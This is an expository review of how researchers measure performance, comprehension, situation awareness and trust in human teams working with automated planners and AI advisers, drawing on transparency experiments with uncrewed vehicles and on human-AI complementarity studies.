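Scoring accuracy requires knowing the right answer, which is why laboratory missions usually have one best vehicle. Average decision time depends on which decisions are included. Researchers often time only correct decisions, which can make a helpful display look slow. Suppose an operator takes 10 seconds on each easy mission and 20 on each hard one, and gets all 50 easy missions right but only 10 of the 50 hard ones. The average time for a correct decision is 11.7 seconds. If a new display helps the operator get 40 of the hard missions right, the average rises to 14.4 seconds, although the operator is no slower on either kind of mission.

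Operators usually have other work, so a researcher may add a secondary task, such as answering radio calls. If operators miss fewer calls with the new display and their decisions about the vehicles stay equally good, the display has probably freed some attention. The researcher has to score both tasks, because an operator can answer more calls by neglecting the vehicles.

Another measure is recovery from machine errors, which covers how long the operator takes to correct a mistake after its first visible sign and how much harm the mistake does in the meantime. An operator who reroutes a vehicle after ten seconds and one who does it after two minutes may finish with the same plan, and so get the same accuracy score. Good machines rarely fail, so researchers usually plant errors to get enough cases to analyse. However, people who see frequent errors may be more watchful than they would be at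 work.

### Scoring the use of advice

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell right advice from wrong advice from how willing they are to accept advice in general. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. Rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −0.25 for 40%. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A second number, the criterion c, is minus the average of the two z values. A negative c means that the operator leans towards accepting.

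Here is an invented comparison of two displays, in which the operator chooses between two vehicles, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hits) | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted (false alarms) | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 | 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 |
| Criterion c | −0.51 | −0.95 |
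| Correct decisions if the planner is right 75% of the time | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Correct decisions if the planner is right 90% of the time | 87.0% | 89.5% |

People using display B accept more advice, both correct and incorrect, and are worse at telling the two apart. With the better planner, they still make more correct decisions because there is less incorrect advice to accept. An operator who accepted every plan without reading it would do even better, deciding correctly 90% of the time.

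*The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* reports a small example of acceptance rising without better discrimination. People accepted 51% of the correct answers to tricky problems when the source was labelled as ChatGPT and 47% when it was labelled "Computer". Their acceptance of tempting wrong answers rose by the same amount, from 50% to 54%, and d′ stayed near zero. The change in c was not significant, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about labels.

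Sensitivity is unreliable when there are few correct or few wrong recommendations. The z-score of a 0% or 100% rate is infinite, so researchers commonly replace a count of 0 with 0.5. An operator who accepts none of 25 wrong recommendations then gets a false alarm rate of 2%, but one who accepts none of three gets 17%.

### The 2024 vehicle experiment

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used this kind of scoring in an experiment with 131 students. On each of 200 missions, participants had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles. The right choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily it could be detected, how much each factor mattered for that mission, and conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender proposed one of the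 two vehicles, but it was wrong on 25% of missions because it missed a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. After each mission, participants learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

Participants completed 100 missions with each of two displays, in counterbalanced order. The low-transparency display showed how much importance the Recommender gave each factor. The high-transparency display also showed bar graphs of the Recommender's calculations, with a symbol for every condition it had taken into account and a green border around the vehicle it rated better on each factor. Participants could therefore catch a mistake by noticing, for example, that rain appeared on the map but not on the graph.

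| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | No significant effect |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| Criterion c | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 0.09 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
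| Usability (SUS, 0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 | 0.05 |

The effect sizes are partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that goes with the display. By convention 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. (One of the paper's own summary tables has the two acceptance rates the wrong way round, but the detailed table and the statistical tests agree on the order given here.)

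These rates imply that correct decisions rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%, almost entirely because people accepted right advice more often. The high-transparency display helped them tell good advice from bad. If it had only made them more willing to accept advice, raising acceptance of right advice to 91% would have cut rejection of wrong advice to about 63%, but that rate stayed at 73%. People still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, and Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers about over-reliance.

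The experiment also tested whether showing the machine's confidence helps. On each mission, 67 of the participants saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60% confidence. This made no overall difference to any measure. Participants used the information, but its effects roughly cancelled out. When the Recommender was highly confident, they accepted 91% of right advice and rejected only 64% of wrong advice, compared with 87% and 74% when it was somewhat confident. About 88% of their decisions were correct when it was highly confident, slightly below the 90% they would have achieved by always accepting its advice.

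Two earlier experiments also added information in steps. In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), a planner offered a first- and second-choice plan at three levels of transparency. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level, while workload and response time did not. On three of the eight missions at each level, the planner was wrong because it left out outside information such as the commander's intent. Its calculation could otherwise be sound, so participants had to notice what was missing, which is a different test from the 2024 errors. With only three such missions per level, each participant's rate of correct rejection can take only four values.

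*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) compared three displays. The first showed vehicle positions and proposed routes, the second added the planner's reasoning, and the third added both the reasoning and uncertainties. With the fuller displays, people performed better and calibrated their trust better without a significant rise in perceived workload, but they took longer to respond.

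Experts may use displays differently from students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three simulator studies with licensed nuclear plant crews. The first two appeared to confirm the benefits of transparency when the displays covered individual components, such as controllers. In the third, automation ran whole procedures. Tatasciore and colleagues cite this work as a caution that transparency at that scale can change people's roles and have unexpected effects.

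### From better results to a more transparent display

A researcher who treats better performance as evidence of transparency is inferring a cause from its effect. If a task requires people to understand the machine, the displays differ only in what they disclose about it, and people do better with the display that discloses more, then better understanding would explain the result, but so would several other things.

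The high-transparency display may have done part of the task for participants. With the low-transparency display in the 2024 experiment, participants had to work out how rain changed a vehicle's travel time. The high-transparency graph gave the adjusted figure and outlined the better vehicle in green. When the advice was right, participants could read the answer off the graph without thinking about how the Recommender worked, but when the advice was wrong, the graph contained the same mistake. This would explain why participants became faster and accepted more right advice but did not reject more wrong advice. A researcher could test this explanation by showing the same graph, including its mistakes, without a recommendation or any mention of a Recommender. If people chose just as well, the benefit probably came from having the travel times calculated for them. That would still be a good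 reason to use the graph, but it would be little evidence of whether people understood the machine.

A team's score would also rise if the machine became more reliable, and companies often release a new algorithm and a new screen together. The 2024 experiment rules out this explanation because the Recommender was right 75% of the time with both displays. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied reliability and transparency separately, assigning 193 people to a more or less reliable machine and a medium- or high-transparency display. As Tatasciore and colleagues summarise the results, higher transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable machine, but did not stop them from accepting too much advice from the more reliable one. Participants may not have examined the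 display closely when they expected the advice to be right.

A persuasive display could also raise accuracy without disclosing anything useful, if it led people to accept more plans without reading them. This would show up only in the missions where the advice was wrong.

Response time also matters, because people who take longer often make better decisions. Stowers and colleagues suggest that people responded more slowly because they had more to read. That is probably right, but people may also have used the time to think about the mission itself. Giving both groups the same fixed time before they could answer would help separate the effects. The 2024 result does not have this problem, because people became both faster and more accurate.

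People also improve with practice, so a display that everyone uses last has an advantage, as the baseline algorithm did in the swarm experiments. Counterbalancing the order removes most of this advantage, but not what people learn from one display and carry over to the other. Someone who learned from the graphs that the Recommender tends to overlook rain could keep checking for rain after the graphs were removed, and the experiment would then underestimate how much the graphs had taught people.

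### Machine alone, human alone, and machine wrong

Comparing two displays shows which is better, but to judge whether the team is worthwhile, a researcher also needs to know how the person and the machine each perform alone. In the 2024 experiment, the machine alone would have scored 75%, and the students got about 83% right in 20 practice missions without advice. With the low-transparency display, the team was no more accurate than the students had been alone, but it was faster, taking under 12 seconds per correct decision rather than about 14. With the high-transparency display, the team was three or four percentage points more accurate than the students alone. That improvement is uncertain because the students did the unaided missions first and might have improved without any advice.

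Trials on which the machine is wrong should be scored separately, because an average can hide what happens on them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and took the most common answer among three raters. When an AI model offered up to three possible answers with brief reasons, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that the model got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on the others. The overall figures hide this large loss of the corrections that make human review useful. The comparison was observational, so differences between the raters may have contributed to these changes.

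Some researchers use only wrong advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline difficult questions, written so that the AI would get them wrong. With advice available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without advice, and nearly twice as confident. This design measures how much damage bad advice can do, but not the benefit of good advice. It also shows the value of letting people decline. The 2024 vehicle task forced a choice between two plans, so it could not record when an operator would have asked for more information.

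### What happens across many experiments

Few experiments report scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that did. It measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

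Teams did better than either people or the AI alone when people were the stronger of the two (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface for two tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an interface tested only on novices may look worse than it would with trained operators.

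The 2024 analysis also found no significant effect from showing people explanations or the AI's confidence. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this may be because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. When they reanalysed the same studies, teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.31). Teams with both explanations and feedback tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the interval for this estimate included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain this result. The idea still makes sense, because people who never learn which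 advice was wrong cannot find out which explanations to distrust. Participants in the 2024 vehicle experiment did get feedback, which may be one reason the graphs helped them.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their review to cover generative AI (*AutoAnalysis*, 2026). They used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. As before, teams did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, so more than nine-tenths of them cannot show whether a team did better than its AI alone.

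This time, explanations did go with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory, since they tested many such factors and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that unfavourable results went unpublished. (Pooled reviews of transparency experiments in particular raise a separate question, about whether different measures agree.)

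### When the machine repeats what the operator knows

A team can also do badly because its members rely on the same evidence. Suppose the operator has a fog report that favours the farther vehicle by odds of 3 to 1, and the planner uses the same report and gives the same odds. An operator who treats these as independent opinions and multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1 is counting one report twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

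Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, an MIT study announced in November 2026, built a mathematical model of it. A person and an AI each have some evidence about which of two answers is right. Each converts it to log odds, a score that is positive for one answer and negative for the other. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

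person's score + β × AI's score

where β is the weight that the person gives the AI, which the researchers call trust. The other quantities are the overlap λ, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and the AI's capability relative to the person's, which is how much evidence each has. The AI makes this person less accurate when its relative capability is below

(β + 2λ − 2) / β

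For example, if the person gives the AI full weight (β = 1) and already has 90% of its evidence (λ = 0.9), the threshold is 0.8, so an AI with less than 80% of the person's capability does harm. An AI with more than about 1.07 times the person's capability would do better alone, so the team is the best choice only between these two levels. Less trust makes harm less likely. If β is 0.5, the AI can do harm only when the overlap is above 75%. But with less trust, the team also makes poorer use of a strong AI.

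The harm in this model is usually small. If the person is right 76% of the time and the AI has 40% of the person's capability, an overlap of 90% lowers the team's accuracy to about 75%. Whatever the person's accuracy, someone who gives the AI full weight loses at most about 1.5 percentage points by ignoring the overlap. Larger losses occur only if the person also trusts the AI too much.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. People who saw responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the scores were 79.5% and 78.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have under the model.

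The researchers also simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's record on that question. When person and AI disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the real participants, and would have raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. That is modest evidence that access to a machine's reasons can improve decisions, at least when the machine is often wrong.

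ChatBench could not test the prediction that AI does harm when it repeats what people know, because the overlap between what people and the AI knew was too small. It was an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and at the low level of trust that people showed, the prediction applies only above about 86%. The data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but could not show how much of it they noticed.

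A military operator and a planner that draw on the same intelligence reports could share far more evidence. In the fog example, a display that named the planner's source would show the operator that the planner's agreement added no new evidence. A researcher could test such a display by giving the fog report to half of the operators beforehand. If naming the source helped, operators who already had the report should become less sure of the planner's choice, while those who had not seen it should still give the advice its full weight.

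## Comprehension: testing what the operator understands

Good results do not show that an operator understood the machine. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) points out that someone can perform competently without being aware of the situation, by coincidence or because automation did the work. To find out what operators understand, researchers have to question them and check the answers against the machine.

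Comprehension has three parts, and researchers can test each one separately. In the vehicle case, suppose the planner passed over the nearest vehicle because of an airspace restriction:

| What the operator knows | Test question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's present state | Which vehicle is the planner proposing? | The farther one |
| Its reasons | Why did it pass over the nearest vehicle? | The airspace restriction |
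| What it will do | Which vehicle will it propose once the restriction ends? | The nearest one |

An operator may know one of these things without the others. An operator who has noticed that the planner never sends vehicles through the northern sector can predict its next choice without knowing about the restriction. Another may know about the restriction but not how the planner weighs fuel, and so predict the wrong vehicle once the restriction ends.

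Questions based on the levels of situation awareness can fail to test whether the operator understands the machine's reasons, because level 2 is about what a situation means. In Uhlarik and Comerford's example, a pilot reaches level 2 by recognising that the terrain ahead is hazardous, which does not require knowing why the autopilot chose that course. Roundtree and colleagues' level 2 example from the swarm study is "Which Collective has achieved a majority support for Target 7?" An operator can answer that from the number of drones supporting the site, without knowing why they support it.

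### Freezing the task

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s, tests what operators know when they can't look at the display. It works as follows:

1. The researcher works out what an operator needs to know to do the task, and writes questions whose answers the simulator can record.
2. The simulator stops at a moment that the operator cannot predict, and the screen goes blank.
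3. The operator answers questions about the situation just before the freeze, such as which vehicle was lowest on fuel.
4. The task resumes, and the researcher repeats the procedure at other unpredictable moments.
5. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record and calculates a separate score for each question or level.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) covers 14 systematic reviews of at least 477 studies. It finds more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any other tool and recommends it as current best practice. Much of that evidence comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley. In 85.5% of 152 studies, SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that used the method as intended.

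These figures are encouraging, but they come from the person who invented the method. They also assume that the predictions were right. If a new display did not improve awareness, a good measure should show no difference, but this calculation would count that as a failure.

Blanking the screen for SAGAT questions can also make operators seem to know less than they do. An operator who can find the fuel figure at a glance has little reason to memorise it, and would get it wrong in the test despite being well informed in practice. Endsley found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, but that doesn't rule out this problem, because people with excellent memories may not bother to memorise the figure either.

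Researchers disagree about how much the freezes disturb people. In Endsley's analysis, 11 studies checked whether freezes harmed performance or workload, and none found that they did. Other reviewers worry that freezes may change the awareness they are meant to measure. For example, an operator who has just answered a question about fuel may watch the fuel more closely. Nobody can freeze a real mission, so the method is mostly limited to simulators.

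### Asking while the display stays visible

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions the operator without freezing the task. The researcher signals that a question is ready, and the operator can wait for a convenient moment to take it. The operator answers with the display still visible, and the researcher records the answer and how long it took. An operator who already knows which vehicle is lowest on fuel might answer in two seconds, while one who has to open several windows might take eight.

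If researchers look only at accuracy, these two operators get the same score, and the test may measure search rather than understanding. Response times help, but they also depend on how easy the display is to read. Operators who postpone questions until they are less busy will seem better informed than they were at the busiest moments. In Endsley's analysis, SPAM detected the predicted difference in only 64% of studies, and it harmed performance or increased workload in six of the 15 studies that checked for these effects.

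The swarm study also left the display visible, but its probe score was the share of correct answers and ignored speed. Each part of a session had six questions, starting at 50 seconds and repeating every minute, which made them easy to anticipate. The last question came at 5 minutes 50 seconds, but a part could last about ten minutes, so the probes did not measure what people understood towards the end.

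Roundtree and colleagues intended the questions as a secondary task, so the questions added work as well as measuring awareness. They suggest the questions may have distracted people using the abstract display, who then needed time to work out what the swarms were doing. Asking the questions at irregular times would make them harder to prepare for but would not remove the extra work.

Guessing makes different kinds of question hard to compare. On the every-drone display, people did worst on questions about the present and scored 65% on questions about the future. This order is odd if people have to perceive a situation before they can understand or project it. But the example of a question about the future, "Will support for Target 1 decrease?", has only two possible answers. If people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess the rest with probability *g* of being right,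 their score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

On yes-or-no questions, where the chance *g* of guessing correctly is 0.5, a score of 65% means people knew only about 30% of the answers. For a question with many possible answers, such as "What collectives are investigating Target 3?", the same score would mean they knew nearly 65%.

A researcher could separate what operators know from what they look up by asking the same questions with the screen visible at some moments and blank at others. If operators got 85% right with the screen and 55% without it, about 30 percentage points would come from looking things up. This matters because an operator who can look up the answer is better off than one who can't, but worse off when something goes wrong than one who already knows it.

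### Rating one's own awareness

Self-rating is much cheaper. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people finish the task and then rate three things from 1 (low) to 7 (high): their understanding of the situation, the demand it made on their attention, and the supply of attention they had for it. The score is

understanding − (demand − supply)

The averages from the swarm study show how the formula works:

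| | Every-drone display | Abstract display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.96 | 6.07 | +1.11 |
| Demand | 5.04 | 5.07 | +0.03 |
| Supply | 4.71 | 5.68 | +0.97 |
| SART score | 4.96 − (5.04 − 4.71) = 4.63 | 6.07 − (5.07 − 5.68) = 6.68 | +2.05 |

The abstract display scores 2.05 points higher, but only 1.11 of those points come from reported understanding. The other 0.94 come from reported attention, almost entirely because people using the abstract display said they had more attention to give (supply). This could be an effect of the display, but those people could also have been more motivated or better rested, especially as the two groups came from different universities.

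SART scores can range from −5 to 13, and very different ratings can produce the same score. One person using the abstract display scored 13, which requires the highest ratings for understanding and supply and the lowest for demand. This person apparently gave full attention to a task that demanded hardly any. The lowest score, on the every-drone display, was −1. A negative score requires demand to exceed supply, not the reverse, as Roundtree and colleagues write. For example, ratings of 2 for understanding, 5 for demand and 2 for supply give 2 − (5 − 2) = −1.

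Demand matters because busy people may understand less. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. But researchers can find such a relationship only if they measure awareness and workload separately. SART subtracts demand from the score, so a busy operator who understood everything would still lose points.

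### Felt and tested understanding

People's ratings of their own awareness are a poor guide to how well they answer questions about the situation. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, some studies found moderate correlations between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. SART scores did correlate with workload ratings and confidence. In one study that asked people how confident they were in their probe answers, those with higher SART scores tended to be more confident but less accurate.

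Task results can distort these ratings too. People may overrate their awareness after succeeding, even if they had little idea what was going on, and underrate it after failing.

The probes may account for part of the disagreement, because a score based on a dozen questions is imprecise, and an imprecise measure can't correlate strongly with anything. But imprecision doesn't explain why SART correlates with confidence instead. Most of the tools in the 2026 review have also been used with healthcare workers, who differ greatly from people supervising robots, so the size of the gap in human-machine teams is uncertain.

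Asking operators how confident they are in each answer lets researchers compare how well they think they understand the system with how well they score, on the same scale. An operator who is 90% confident on average but answers only 65% of the questions correctly is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Wrong answers given with confidence are the most useful to designers, because operators would not have thought to check them.

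### Predicting and describing the machine

In a prediction test, the researcher presents a situation the operator has not seen before, asks what the machine will do, then runs the machine and compares its action with the operator's answer. Researchers can also test operators' mental models, their internal pictures of how the machine works. The National Academies committee lists several methods, including having people think aloud during the task, interviewing them with structured questions, and asking them to explain the system to themselves.

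Predictions can be scored against a correct answer, but people can predict correctly without understanding much. If the planner proposes an aircraft on 80% of missions, an operator who always predicts an aircraft will score 80%. An operator's theory can also be false but still fit the planner's choices, as the decision tree for the rescue engineer could. Someone who thinks the planner avoids the northern sector because of fog, when the real reason is the restriction, will predict correctly until only one of the two is present. Researchers therefore need to choose cases in which likely misunderstandings would lead to wrong predictions.

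Descriptions can reveal the false theory directly, because the operator will mention the fog. But they favour articulate people, and a skilled operator may anticipate the planner well without being able to say how. Others may repeat what they learned in training without being able to apply it. Thinking aloud also takes attention away from the task, and an interviewer who asks whether airspace affected the plan has given a hint. To score the answers fairly, a researcher needs a list of the machine's actual rules and judges who don't know which display each person used.

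The committee found that new methods for measuring mental models were appearing faster than evidence that they worked. It called for research on the methods' reliability and validity, and hoped that researchers would settle on a common set so that results would be comparable.

### An Army experiment with three displays

If operators take in what a display tells them, adding information should improve their answers. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory. Forty-five college students monitored a simulated ground vehicle as it accompanied a squad of soldiers along a fixed route. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of them to each display:

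- The *status display* had green, yellow or red icons for the vehicle's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications.
- The *hazard display* added areas where shelling, radio jamming or difficult terrain might affect the vehicle, and areas where conditions were favourable.
- The *forecast display* also showed which areas were uncertain and what condition the vehicle would be in at the end of the route.

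After about 45 minutes of training, participants watched six scenarios and answered eight questions, each of them 18 times. These are the results for four of the questions and for one measure of trust, on which scores could range from 11 to 77:

| Measure | Status | Hazard | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
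| What type of hazard did the vehicle last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust, before and after | 54.6 → 52.7 | 57.2 → 60.7 | 61.5 → 60.1 |

The status display had no information about hazards, so Boyce and colleagues left out the hazard questions when they compared all three groups. On the remaining four questions, the averages were 78% for the status and hazard displays and 76% for the forecast display. A test of all four questions together found a difference between the groups (p = 0.014), but no follow-up comparison was significant. The researchers counted this as partial support for their prediction that awareness would increase with each addition, although the averages did not increase. A separate comparison of the hazard and forecast displays found no sign of a difference (p = 0.98).

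Neither comparison included the only "why" question. Boyce and colleagues left it out of the second because its answers correlated too closely with those about the last hazard. They kept a question about how many times participants had stopped to answer questions, which is unrelated to understanding the vehicle. The vehicle also had no choice of route to explain, so the "why" question was about the effects of its surroundings rather than its reasoning.

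People scored only 31% on that question with the status display. Boyce and colleagues write that "I don't know" would have been the correct answer when a display did not show the information. If they scored the question that way, people gave some other answer more than two-thirds of the time, although they had no way of knowing the reason.

Trust rose only in the group with the hazard display. The change in trust differed significantly across the groups overall (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly. A second scale, about robots, showed no significant effect (p = 0.68). With two independent tests, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will reach significance by luck. The scale on which trust rose was about automation in general, with statements such as "I am wary of automation", so it may not have measured what people thought of this vehicle.

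The experiment was too small to show that the displays were equally good for comprehension. With 15 people per group, a comparison of two groups has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Boyce and colleagues thought the results would serve better as a pilot study. They do not say whether participants could see the display while answering the questions, though they tested participants' memory beforehand because the task required remembering information.

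### Why more detail may not help

When Boyce and colleagues asked people which parts of the display they had found useful, 12 of the 15 with the forecast display named the current status icons. None named the predicted status icons or the uncertain areas. The forecast display showed more information, but people mostly used the information that everyone had.

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) offers a mathematical account of why this can happen. It studies explanations of a reward function, the rule that determines how much reward a machine gets in each situation. A complete explanation would list every situation and its reward. A simpler one groups similar situations, as a map might use one colour for all the places a robot should avoid.

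The information bottleneck is a method for choosing the groups. It looks for the explanation that makes this quantity as large as possible:

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

Here X is the original situation, Y is its reward and Z is the group that the explanation puts it in. I(Y; Z) is how much a person can learn about the reward from the group, and I(X; Z) is how much detail about the original situation the group preserves. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The number β sets the penalty for detail, so a higher β favours simpler explanations.

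Suppose a map has four equally likely squares, two good and two bad, and β is 0.3:

| Explanation | Bits about reward | Bits of detail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour for every square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One colour for good squares, another for bad | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A different colour for each square | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Two colours, each covering one good and one bad square | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |

Giving each square its own colour doubles the detail without adding information about the reward. Using two colours that each include both good and bad squares is even worse, because people have to learn a distinction that doesn't help them.

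Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities matched what people experienced. In one experiment, participants saw a coloured map of a five-by-five grid and had to find the route that collected the most reward. The maps had one to eight regions. Some grouped squares by reward and others by row or column, so two equally detailed maps could differ greatly in usefulness. In another experiment, the rewards depended on how blue a sample was. Each analysis included 45 people.

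The researchers measured understanding in two ways. First, participants ranked features by importance, and their score was the number of paired comparisons shared by their ranking and the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons across both. Second, participants drew the best route they could. If the best possible route earned 3 points, the worst −2 and the participant's 2, the score was 1 − (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The researchers measured workload with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The analysis used the average squared error that someone would make in predicting rewards from the map, instead of bits of information about reward.

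| Task | Error and ranking score | Error and route score | Detail and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, rewards changing gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, rewards changing gradually | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, rewards changing in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

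These correlations mostly support the account. People understood less when the map was a poor guide to the rewards, and workload tended to be higher with more detailed maps. The link with workload was significant in only one of the four cases, but it became significant in both experiments when the researchers combined the two versions of each task and allowed for differences between people.

The very high correlations for ranking may show little more than that people can read a coloured map, because anyone who read the colours off the map would rank the squares about as well as the map allowed. Drawing a route is harder because people have to apply what they read. In the colour experiment, they also had to transfer it from a separate chart to the grid. Sanneman and colleagues think this may be why better explanations did not lead to significantly better routes. Some people also found the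 best route by guessing.

A designer could use these results to set a limit on workload, find how much detail fits within it, and choose the explanation that best predicts the rewards. In the vehicle case, that might mean leaving out twenty sensor readings that do not affect the choice. But this approach requires knowing the machine's true reward function, as the researchers did in these experiments. Without it, a simplified explanation will be less accurate.

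The method also favours explanations that help operators predict the planner's decisions over explanations that give the reasons for them. Labelling each vehicle "suitable" or "unsuitable" could let the operator predict exactly which ones the planner would accept, with very little detail. But the label would not include the airspace restriction, so it would not help the operator notice a restriction that was obsolete.

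## Trust: attitude, reliance and calibration

An operator who learns that the planner is using an obsolete airspace restriction should trust its plan less and reject it. Operators do not always respond this way, so researchers need to measure trust and reliance separately from comprehension. The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that draws on research about trust between people and in machines.

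Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the planner and intend to use it, but still choose a vehicle by hand because setting up the planner would take too long. A researcher who defined trust as reliance would have to record this operator as distrustful.

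Calibration is the match between trust and what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, which is relying on a machine when one should not. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

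Lee and See also consider how specific trust is. One operator may trust the planner in clear weather and doubt it in fog, while another trusts it equally in both. If the planner is worse in fog, the first operator's trust fits each situation better, even if both operators trust it equally on average.

People can base trust on a machine's performance (what it has achieved), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). A display of the planner's reasons mainly shows its process. Operators who find out after each mission whether the planner was right also learn about its performance, so they may calibrate their trust without the display.

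### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) lists them all. The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and are scored in reverse, so a rating of 1 counts as 7. The other seven include "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". The trust score is the average of the twelve item scores.

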